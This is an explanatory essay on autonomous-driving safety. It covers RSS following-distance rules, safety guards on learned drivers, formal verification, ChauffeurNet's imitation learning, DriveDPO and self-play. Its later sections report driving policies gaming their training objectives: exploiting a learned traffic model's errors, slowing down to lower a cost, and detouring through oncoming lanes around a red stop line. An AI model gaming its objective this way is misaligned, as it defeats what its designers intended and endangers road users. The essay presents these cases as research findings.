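The 2017 paper proposed a stricter set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It sets limits on how badly other drivers might reasonably behave and requires the car to stay safe within those limits, rather than predicting what they will do. It formalises five pieces of common sense: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The aim is that the car never causes a crash. RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't prevent other cars from hitting it.

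For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean the following:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| v₁, v₂ | speeds of the rear car and the front car |
| ρ | response time of the rear car |
| a | the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time |
| b₁ | the least the rear car will brake after that |
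| b₂ | the most the front car might brake |

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b₁ is 4 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 metres during the response time, plus 1 metre because it is accelerating. It is then moving at 22 m/s and needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or a gap of 2.8 seconds.

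If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has the response time to react, then must brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. While the gap is safe there can be no collision, and at the moment it stops being safe there is still just enough room to stop. Every dangerous period therefore ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. Checking the current gap is thus enough to rule out rear-end collisions at any later time, which the one-second paths of 2016 could not do. When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest.

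RSS does not depend on how the car makes its decisions, so it can supervise a learned policy. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one way to do this, called the simplex architecture. A complex driving system normally controls the car. When the gap becomes unsafe, a switch hands control to a simple program that performs the required braking. The switch returns control to the complex system once the gap is comfortably safe.

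### Objections and replies

Like other written rules, the formula protects the car only from vehicles that the car's perception software detects. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses a recorded street scene in which perception software missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames.

Mobileye proposes redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect every object. If each misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours and their errors are independent, both miss it only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can then test each subsystem separately, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. If just 1% of one subsystem's misses coincide with the other's, perhaps because fog impairs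 both, they both miss an object once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times too often.

The formula also depends on assumed braking values. In the example above, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops in 20 metres, and in the worst case the rear car needs 5 metres more than it has and hits the front car at about 23 km/h. A higher assumed value would prevent this but lengthen every gap. At the extreme, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap would grow to 81.5 metres. The 2017 paper acknowledges this trade-off and argues that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

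Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show how much the safe following distance depends on the road surface. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded their work. With both cars travelling at 25 m/s and a response time of half a second, the safe distance is 40.5 metres if both have good brakes on a good surface. It rises to 695.3 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car isn't. Nobody would accept a gap that long on a dry summer road, but 40.5 metres would be far too short on ice. The car also doesn't know its own braking ability exactly, since worn tyres, hot brakes or a puddle can reduce it.

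Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own limits and its own proof. A car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather would switch to the limits for ice before it detected any. This makes the distances practical, but the guarantee holds only if the car has picked the right set of conditions, and there is still some chance that it hasn't.

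Long gaps also take up road space. With cars 4.5 metres long, the 56.5-metre gap allows about 1,180 cars an hour in each lane, compared with about 1,620 under the two-second rule. Mobileye replies that automated cars can react faster and brake harder than people. Cutting the response time to 0.3 seconds shortens the gap to about 34 metres and raises the flow to about 1,860 cars an hour, more than under the two-second rule. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper, also extends the rules to smoother ways of braking while keeping the guarantee. These measures help in steady traffic, but they don't help a car stopped behind an obstacle with no permitted way round it.

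### Rule checks on learned drivers

In 2025, Waymo described an onboard check of its cars' planned paths, and two simulation studies from 2026 measure how such checks affect a learned driver. Both use Fail2Drive, a set of short simulated routes with rare hazards. Each hazard appears once in a familiar form and once with unfamiliar objects or layouts.

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a guard to a trained end-to-end driver without retraining it. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering, and the guard changes the driver's command to the nearest one within every limit. At a red light, for example, the limit depends on the highest speed from which the car can still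 stop, √(2bd), where b is its braking and d is the distance left. With 18 metres left and braking of 4 m/s², that speed is 12 m/s, so the guard would slow a car travelling at 14 m/s.

With the guard, the car successfully completed 81.3% of unfamiliar routes, up from 70.7%, and 92.3% of familiar ones, down slightly from 93.3%. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. In one case the driver mistook a painted wall for open road, and the guard stopped the car because its obstacle rule also used radar, which detects solid objects without recognising them. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the unguarded success rates come from a public leaderboard and the guarded ones from the team's own runs.

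With the guard, however, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and the car ran out of time on more routes. The guard can reject a dangerous command but can't plan a better route, so when the driver headed into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car.

The other study, *AutoAgent0* (2026), found a greater cost when the check was a plain version of RSS that could only request braking. The driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but the success rate fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. This supports the objection about excessive caution, at least on routes chosen for their difficulty. The study then tested a broader written check of its own and added other components one at a time:

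| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned driver alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a written check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of objects as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With a recovery planner as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The written check alone removed almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed fewer routes because it often had no safe alternative to stopping. The recovery planner supplies alternatives by using a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to choose a manoeuvre such as reversing or passing on one side. The written check must approve the resulting path. Adding the planner raised the success rate but nearly tripled the collisions, because the car tried to get past obstacles instead of waiting behind them. The model also takes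 seconds to respond, which is slow for traffic.

Perception causes many of the remaining failures, since the system succeeds more often when given perfect information. But even when it knew exactly where everything was, it had about one collision every nine routes. Its check scores each path and accepts those above a threshold, which is weaker than proving that the car can always stop. A written check therefore doesn't necessarily guarantee safety.

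Guan and colleagues warn that such filters can hide the planner's weaknesses, and that frequent emergency braking may lead to rear-end collisions. They want researchers to report how often a filter intervenes. In the full version of *AutoAgent0*, the recovery planner intervened about 20 times per kilometre. Even allowing for the difficulty of the routes, this learned driver needs far more help than the one Mobileye describes, which is already competent and has the filter as a backup.

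### How far formal proof has come

A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases that nobody has tested. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that a car following RSS never hits the car ahead in its lane. They also derived monitors that check whether the car's motion still fits the proof's model while it is driving.

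The proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. Koopman and colleagues had found that the formula can fail otherwise. For example, if a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² approaches one at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², with no delay, the formula gives a safe distance of 31.25 metres, because the rear car would come to rest behind the front one. But the rear car gains 33.3 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it hits the front car while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for this case.

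Proving something about a learned driver is much harder, because the proof has to deal with the network's own calculations. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images at a constant 20 mph. They used bound propagation, which takes a range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the network's output cannot leave. For each place on the route, they took a clear image and an image in fog, at night or in low sun, and considered every blend of the two:

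x(s) = x(clear) + s × (x(fog) − x(clear)), with s between 0 and 1

All these images depend on a single number, s, which keeps the calculation manageable. The simulated car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues calculated from this that it could tolerate a steering error of about 0.84 degrees sustained for 1.85 seconds. They certified a network for a condition if no combination of blends along the route could raise its average steering error above that limit.

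They tested two networks on each of two roads in three conditions, twelve cases in all. They certified five, and the car stayed in its lane in all five when they drove it in the simulator. The car left its lane in five of the seven cases they could not certify. In the other two it drove without trouble, because the failures the calculation found would occur only if fog or darkness varied along the road in an especially unfavorable way.

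The method also found problems between the usual test conditions. For one network, the steering error was 69% of the limit in full-strength fog but just over the limit at 41% strength. In low sun, it was 37% of the limit at full strength and 187% at an intermediate strength. A calculation for full strength alone would have certified both cases, yet the car left its lane in both. The test drives used full-strength fog and low sun, so the larger errors at intermediate strengths don't explain the failures, and staying within the steering limit must not have been enough to keep the car in its lane.

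A certificate limits only the extra error that bad visibility causes, not the error that the network makes in clear weather. In one certified case, the car used its entire 2.19-foot margin, to the nearest hundredth of a foot. The certificates cover only steering on two simulated roads, not whether the car would brake for a pedestrian or give way to a lorry. The largest network had about 102,000 simple units in its layers. Guan and colleagues conclude that formal verification of large end-to-end drivers is still much less developed than benchmark testing, and that public evidence for their safety still consists mainly of test scores.

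## Waymo's 2018 experiment in copying human driving

A car can also learn by copying good driving instead of learning from its own mistakes. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a neural network at Waymo on about 60 days of expert driving and found that copying alone was not enough. On a narrow street, the network sometimes got stuck behind a parked car and sometimes hit it. Most of the paper is about what Waymo added to fix this.

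### From a drawing of the scene to a path

ChauffeurNet did only the planning. Separate perception software processed the camera and lidar data, and the network received the result as a top-down drawing. The drawing covered 80 by 80 metres, with 64 metres ahead of the car. It included lanes, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits and the intended route. Other road users appeared as plain boxes, with their positions over the past second, and a trail of dots marked where the car had been over the past eight seconds. The network output a path of ten points, 0.2 seconds apart, which a controller turned into steering and acceleration.

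The network received a drawing of the scene with road users shown as boxes, so it didn't have to learn what a cyclist looks like. The drawings also let Waymo edit training scenes, since moving a box is much easier than altering camera images to match.

The paper's abstract gives the number of training examples as 30 million, while its data section gives about 26 million. The paper equates both figures with about 60 days of driving. At one example every 0.2 seconds, 60 days of driving would produce 25.9 million examples, so the smaller figure fits better.

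### How small errors compound

Copying failed mainly because of distribution shift. Small errors took the network into positions that the experts rarely visited, where it made larger errors.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a policy differs from the expert in a fraction ε of decisions, measured in situations from the expert's own driving. If a drive lasts T decisions and each can cost between 0 and 1, then

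J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a drive, π is the copy and π* is the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The first error comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and if the policy is completely lost afterwards, all T − t + 1 decisions from then on are wrong. Adding this up over every t gives about T²ε/2.

For example, suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong:

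| Length of drive | Expected wrong decisions if it always recovers at once | If it never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 seconds | 0.1 | 48 | 100 |

A drive ten times as long produces ten times as many errors if the car can recover from them, and almost a hundred times as many if it can't. More data can lower ε, but that reduces the number of errors only in proportion.

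Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learned policy drives, an expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. The extra loss is then at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert drives from then on. This is a big improvement when the expert can easily recover from the error, such as a small drift, but not when the first error is a crash. Wayve's 2018 car also learned from situations that its own policy had got into, but Waymo wanted to avoid putting its drivers in such situations.

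The squared bound describes the worst case, and later results depend heavily on their assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the extra error need only grow in proportion to the length of the drive. The proof requires a consistent expert, a network capable of matching that expert exactly, a single policy for every step and a particular training loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that such guarantees suit discrete choices, like moves in chess. It shows that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Copying still works with continuous actions if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. Careful drivers don't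 produce data like that, so Waymo had to create some.

### Stopping only when the car is already slowing

The trail of dots caused a different problem. When a human driver brakes for a stop sign, the dots get closer together, so a network can predict the rest of the stop from the dots without using the sign. This works well on recordings. But when the network drives, the dots show its own past motion, and they get closer together only after it has begun to brake. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a network may never stop for a stop sign.

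de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a similar case in which the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. They also reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two networks that differed only in whether they received the car's past path. The one with the past path predicted human driving better but drove much worse, with 6.49 collisions on average against 3.38.

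Researchers disagree about the cause. De Haan and colleagues think the network treats an effect of the driver's decision as its cause, and they propose finding the true causes by experiment. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that this is ordinary distribution shift, made worse by feedback. Once a car brakes by mistake, its previous action is braking, which predicts more braking. If they are right, sufficiently varied data or practice in a simulator could often solve the problem without further help from an expert. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each known case has needed its own fix or costly expert labelling, and calls these problems as a group "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

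To fix this, Waymo deleted the car's past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only its current position. This resembles the noise that Wayve added to its motion data in 2019. Waymo's change seems to have worked for stop signs, since the final network behaved correctly in all 20 simulated scenarios with and without a sign.

The problem persists in much newer systems. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. When a stationary obstacle was in the car's lane in simulation, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The model had detected the obstacle, since a simple decoder could detect its presence almost perfectly from the model's internal signals. But the model's planned speed depended mainly on its past speed. On recordings of real driving, removing the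 speed history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras.

The model's written reasoning had little influence on its planned path. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Letting the model replan as it approached didn't help. In 24 reconstructions of real scenes, adding a stationary vehicle raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid it. The model could brake, since guiding its path generation away from the obstacle's exact position cut the 58.1% figure to 14.5% without retraining.

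### Waymo's other corrections

To teach ChauffeurNet to recover, Waymo altered some of the recorded paths. It moved the midpoint of a path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth curve back to the original endpoint. Waymo gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve for no reason.

Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. Waymo kept them on purpose and added penalties for both outcomes. The collision penalty is

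L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

where W and H are the drawing's width and height in pixels, B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a given pixel, and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. The sum runs over all pixels, so the penalty grows with the overlap between the car and anything it might hit. The penalty for leaving the road works the same way. On ordinary recordings, the collision penalty soon has almost no effect, because experts don't crash and the network quickly learns to stay near their paths. The altered paths keep it useful throughout training.

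Altered paths can also make the imitation loss conflict with the penalty. If a path runs through a parked car, the imitation loss trains the network to copy the collision, while the penalty trains it to avoid one. To address this, Waymo tried halving the weight of the imitation loss in every example. It also tried imitation dropout, which switched off the imitation loss in a random half of the examples and left it at full strength in the rest.

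### Twenty scenarios with a parked car

Waymo compared five versions in simulation, with 20 scenarios for each type of situation. All five handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. The parked-car scenarios used four locations and five starting speeds, and another set started the car off-centre on a curve.

| Version | Training | Parked car | Off-centre start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
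| M0 | Copying, with past motion hidden in half the examples | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| M1 | M0 plus altered paths | Hit it about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds |
| M2 | M1 plus penalties | Hit it about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds |
| M3 | M2 with imitation at half weight | Hit it about half the time | Always recovered |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | Hit it 10% of the time | Always recovered |

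Penalizing collisions did little to stop the model from hitting the parked car until Waymo also introduced imitation dropout. Imitation had the same average weight in M3, which lacked dropout, and M4, which used it, so the total amount of imitation can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that half of M4's training examples had no imitation loss to counteract the penalties.

M4's 10% means two collisions in 20 scenarios. Bansal and colleagues caution that this does not measure the model's absolute performance, because in some scenarios the car approached too fast to get round the obstacle and they had no perfect driver for comparison. Waymo also chose difficult scenarios, so the figure can't be used to estimate the crash rate on ordinary streets. M3 did better than M4 when the car came up very fast behind a slower one. In that situation, M4 twice tried to go round and grazed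 the edge of the road.

Waymo then put M4 in a real car in place of the usual planner. It handled turns and stop signs, but the paper provides videos of these drives but no distances or takeover counts. The model's view of 40 metres to each side was too short for some junctions, since a car at 72 km/h covers that distance in two seconds. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the model was "not yet fully competitive" with conventional motion planning. They expected the biggest gains to come from practising rare situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. However, a policy trained that way can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

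### Why the worse driver scored better on recordings

Waymo also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, measuring the distance between each planned path and the human's. M0's paths were closer to the human paths than M4's were, even though M0 drove far worse.

M0 was trained only to match human paths from positions that humans had reached, and the test measured exactly that. M4 was also trained to avoid collisions, which reduced some of this accuracy. The test did not expose M0's main weakness, its inability to recover from bad positions, because every example started from a good one. When Waymo repeated the test with altered starting positions, M0 made larger errors than M1. An open-loop test can therefore reveal this weakness if it includes positions that good drivers avoid. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop tests penalise valid alternatives, such as passing a van a little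 wider than the human did, and often leave out how other road users would react.

A policy can even score well on recordings without sensing the road. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes how simple networks got competitive scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, from little more than the car's own motion and a route command. One such network, AD-MLP, completed none of its routes successfully in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test.

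Bench2Drive has 220 short simulated routes. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from both kinds of test. Across seven methods, they found no significant correlation between distance from the human path and driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance error of the seven and the second-worst driving score. A newer test called NAVSIM did much better. It plays a planned path forward for four seconds among recorded traffic that doesn't react, and calculates

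score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between this score and the Bench2Drive score was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was still imperfect: the method with the best collision result in NAVSIM came only fifth in Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

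### High scores on familiar hazards

Closed-loop tests also cover only the situations their designers include. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) ran two leading end-to-end policies with high Bench2Drive scores, without retraining, on 100 new routes with common hazards. Seventy-five routes had work zones, 10 had pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't, and 15 had road users hidden behind vehicles or buildings.

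| Policy | Sensors | Bench2Drive score | Safe2Drive score | Safe2Drive routes with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAD | Cameras, lidar and radar | 94.70 | 39.95 | 43% |
| SimLingo | Cameras only | 85.07 | 41.00 | 45% |

Sahu and colleagues used simulated towns from the policies' training data, so unfamiliar streets don't explain the drop. The averages mostly reflect work zones, where cones and barrels change which part of the road is a lane. Both policies often misjudged the new layout. The results for hidden road users are less clear. The paper reports that SimLingo succeeded on 80% of those routes and had a collision on 40%, but a route with a collision should not count as a success.

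In one scenario, a child runs into the road on a stormy night. LEAD's cameras showed the child 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car alternately braked and accelerated before hitting the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo had only 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. Steady braking at 5 m/s², a plausible figure for a wet road, would have slowed LEAD by about 22 km/h and SimLingo by about 12 km/h. SimLingo therefore could not have stopped in time, and a careful driver would have had to approach more slowly.

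Sahu and colleagues also propose a stricter score that penalises failing to brake before a crash, hitting cones and driving jerkily. LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. Most of the further drop comes from the comfort component. Without the comfort multiplier, the scores are 36.88 and 37.58, only slightly below the ordinary ones.

### Training on preferences

Copying has another weakness, which *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with emergency braking. If the human stopped two metres behind a lorry, ordinary imitation losses penalise a plan that stops two metres earlier and one that stops two metres later equally, because both are the same distance from the human's path, even though the later one touches the lorry.

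DriveDPO chooses among 8,192 standard paths derived from human driving. In its first stage, it trains the policy to give each path a probability proportional to

(similarity to the human path)⁰·¹ × (NAVSIM score)

so halving a path's NAVSIM score halves its target probability, while halving its similarity lowers the target by only about 7%. A path with a serious collision scores zero and should get no probability at all.

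The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, a method from the training of language models. The software samples 1,024 paths from the policy and picks the one with the best combined score as the winner, a_w. The loser, a_l, is the path closest to the human's among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3. Training then minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(a_w)/π₀(a_w)) − log(π(a_l)/π₀(a_l)) ] )

where π₀ is a fixed reference policy, β is 0.1 and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under π₀. ChauffeurNet's bad examples came from random changes to recorded paths. DriveDPO instead looks among the policy's own likely choices for paths that resemble human driving but are dangerous, which are the ones that copying is worst at rejecting.

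| Training | NAVSIM score |
| --- | --- |
| Copying only | 82.5 |
| Written scoring rules only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, plus preferences with the lowest-scoring path as the loser | 89.3 |
| Both, plus preferences with a human-like but unsafe loser | 90.0 |
| Human drivers | 94.8 |

Most of the improvement over copying comes from the written scoring rules, and preference training adds 1.2 points. Copying still helps, because the version trained on rules alone drove more aggressively and caused more collisions. The formula, rather than a person, picks the winners and losers at every stage, so training misses any danger the formula leaves out. The rules apply only during training, so unlike Mobileye's hard constraints, they can't stop the finished policy from choosing a bad path.

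The closed-loop evidence is weaker. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that open-loop scores should count only as supporting evidence for methods like this, which are meant to improve closed-loop driving. On Bench2Drive, DriveDPO scored 62.02 and succeeded on 30.62% of routes, compared with 30.00% for TCP, an older method. That is a difference of one or two routes out of 220. Shang and colleagues did not report a Bench2Drive result without the preference stage, so the stage's contribution to closed-loop driving is unknown.

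## The New York University driver trained inside a learned model of traffic

Waymo's researchers expected practice in simulation to bring the biggest further gains, because a simulated car can crash without hurting anyone. But simulated traffic that follows hand-written rules imitates human drivers poorly. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) trained a neural network on traffic recordings to serve as the simulator, then trained a driving policy entirely within that network's predictions.

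The recordings were 45 minutes of video from cameras on a 30-storey building beside Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. They covered six freeway lanes and an on-ramp, and contained 5,596 car trajectories. The researchers turned each car's surroundings into a small top-down picture, much like ChauffeurNet's drawings, and added the car's position and velocity. The prediction network f calculates the next state from the states so far, s, and the car's action, a:

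ŝₜ₊₁ = f(s₁:ₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

The action is a change in speed and direction. The random input z stands for whatever the past doesn't determine, such as a nearby driver's decision to change lanes. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a simulated drive.

The policy was trained to keep a penalty low over the whole drive. The penalty rises when the car gets close to other vehicles and, with a fifth of the weight, when it overlaps a lane marking. Because the prediction network is differentiable, training can calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the penalty many steps later.

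### How the policy exploited the model's errors

A policy trained to minimise C alone did very well in the model's predictions, with an average cost of 0.05. But when placed among the recorded cars, it travelled an average of 14.9 metres before crashing or leaving the road, and it never reached the end of the test stretch.

The model's predictions are reliable only for situations and actions like those in the recordings. If no recorded driver swerved hard at speed, its prediction for a hard swerve is arbitrary and may show an empty road. Training steers the driver towards actions with low predicted costs, including actions whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose 100 possible actions all have a true cost of 1, and the model's estimates have random errors of typically 0.1. The lowest estimate will average about 0.75, although that action is no better than the others. Qu, Huang and colleagues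 (2026), in *SAFER*, describe the same bias in planners that use a learned model to choose among manoeuvres.

A car that practised in the real world would eventually correct errors in the learned model, because it would try a swerve and record the result. A fixed set of recordings offers no such correction. Training also pushed this policy towards unfamiliar situations, which a policy that copies recorded driving enters only by accident.

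### Penalising uncertainty

Henaff and colleagues added a second cost, U, for the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. Training then minimises

Σ [ C(ŝₜ) + λU(ŝₜ) ]

over the steps of the simulated drive, with λ set to 0.5. To measure U, they used dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units in each layer of the prediction network. Doing this several times gives several thinned copies, f₁ to f_K, and U measures how much their predictions differ:

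U = Σⱼ Varₖ( fₖ(s, a, z)ⱼ )

where j runs over all the numbers in the prediction and Varₖ is the variance across the copies. Suppose three copies predict that the car ahead will be 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 metres away. The variance is about 0.007. For an unfamiliar swerve they might predict 4, 10 and 16 metres, which gives a variance of 24. The researchers rescaled U so that it is zero whenever the disagreement is no larger than the average on the training data.

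| Training | Predicted cost C | Uncertainty U | C + 0.5U | Drives completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 540.65 | 0% |
| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 73.5% |

The policy with the higher predicted cost drove far better, because its predictions were closer to the truth. The paper also compares the method with simpler ones, averaging the learned policies over three training runs:

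| Driver | Metres travelled | Drives completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded humans | 209.4 | 100% |
| Uncertainty penalty, best version | 171.2 | 74.8% |
| Copying whole drives inside the model | 157.4 | 63.7% |
| No action (constant speed and direction) | 87.3 | 16.2% |
| Copying one step at a time | 73.8 | 7.3% |

One-step copying did worse than not steering or braking at all. Copying did much better when the policy had to match a human's path over many predicted steps, because it then had to deal with the consequences of its own errors. A good part of the improvement over one-step copying therefore comes from practising long drives, and longer drives helped both methods. But the penalty is essential for a policy that minimizes its own cost function instead of copying a human, since that policy scored 0% without it.

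Even with the penalty, policies could still exploit the cost C. Its safety zone grows with speed, so a policy could lower the cost by slowing down. Some policies slowed excessively and sped up only when another car came close. Slow traffic was common in the recordings, so the model's uncertainty about it was low and the penalty did little to discourage it. To remove this incentive, the researchers had to change how training used the cost.

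### What the 2019 test leaves open

The best version of the policy failed about once every 680 metres, on a road that every recorded human driver completed. Some of those failures might not have happened in real traffic, because the other cars followed their recorded paths and could not brake or move over for the test car, as human drivers often would. For the same reason, the test can't show how people would respond to the policy's driving. Henaff and colleagues did not try it in a real car.

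The paper acknowledges that methods of this type can also underestimate uncertainty. The thinned copies share most of their numbers and all of their training data, so they can all make the same mistake. Even when the uncertainty estimate is right, the penalty discourages any unfamiliar action, including an emergency swerve that would prevent a crash. Qu and colleagues say more generally that such penalties give up any improvement that lies beyond the training data.

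MIT Technology Review described a more dramatic failure than the paper does, reporting that a simulated car had learned to make "90-degree turns into oncoming traffic". The paper mentions neither right-angle turns nor oncoming traffic, though it does report unpenalised policies that failed within 20 metres and a copying policy that veered across lanes. The magazine also cites an explanation from Henaff, so the detail may have come from him. The article correctly attributes the failure to a lack of such situations in the training data, but omits that minimising the cost function led the policy to them. It also states that the failure happened in simulation and that the improved policy still drove worse than people.

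### Self-play on a large scale

In self-play, the policy drives all the cars, so simulated traffic can react without recordings. Mobileye had used a version of this in 2016. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) greatly extended the method at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users in each world, all controlled by one network. Each had its own randomly weighted reward, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. A training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days and, at the stated rate of less than $5 per million km, cost under $8,000.

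The policy beat the best earlier results on three simulation benchmarks without any human driving data. In one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged five of those collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long simulated test, it averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't comparable because every other driver in the long test was a copy of the same network, set to put safety first. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about physical roads must wait until someone transfers the policy to those roads.

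Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to use the method for a real city. They trained two much smaller networks on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them, and tested them in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The networks scored only 30 and 29 on one set of routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations. Most came from a difference in how the two simulators define running a light, but in about 16% the car had exploited a loophole. The training simulator penalised it for crossing a red stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car steered around the line through the oncoming lane. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement between predictions would not have helped, because the simulator always applied the same mistaken rule.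 Gigaflow rarely ran red lights even though, as far as the researchers know, it modelled them in much the same way, so the loophole doesn't always lead to violations.

Policies that practise with copies of themselves can also settle on rules that people don't share. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one at a stop line on a side road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the meetings. Hiding the stop lines from the network changed the outcome only once. Two copies can drive safely this way, but a human on the main road would expect to go first. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calls such habits "effective but alien driving conventions" and proposes adding a little human driving data to the training.

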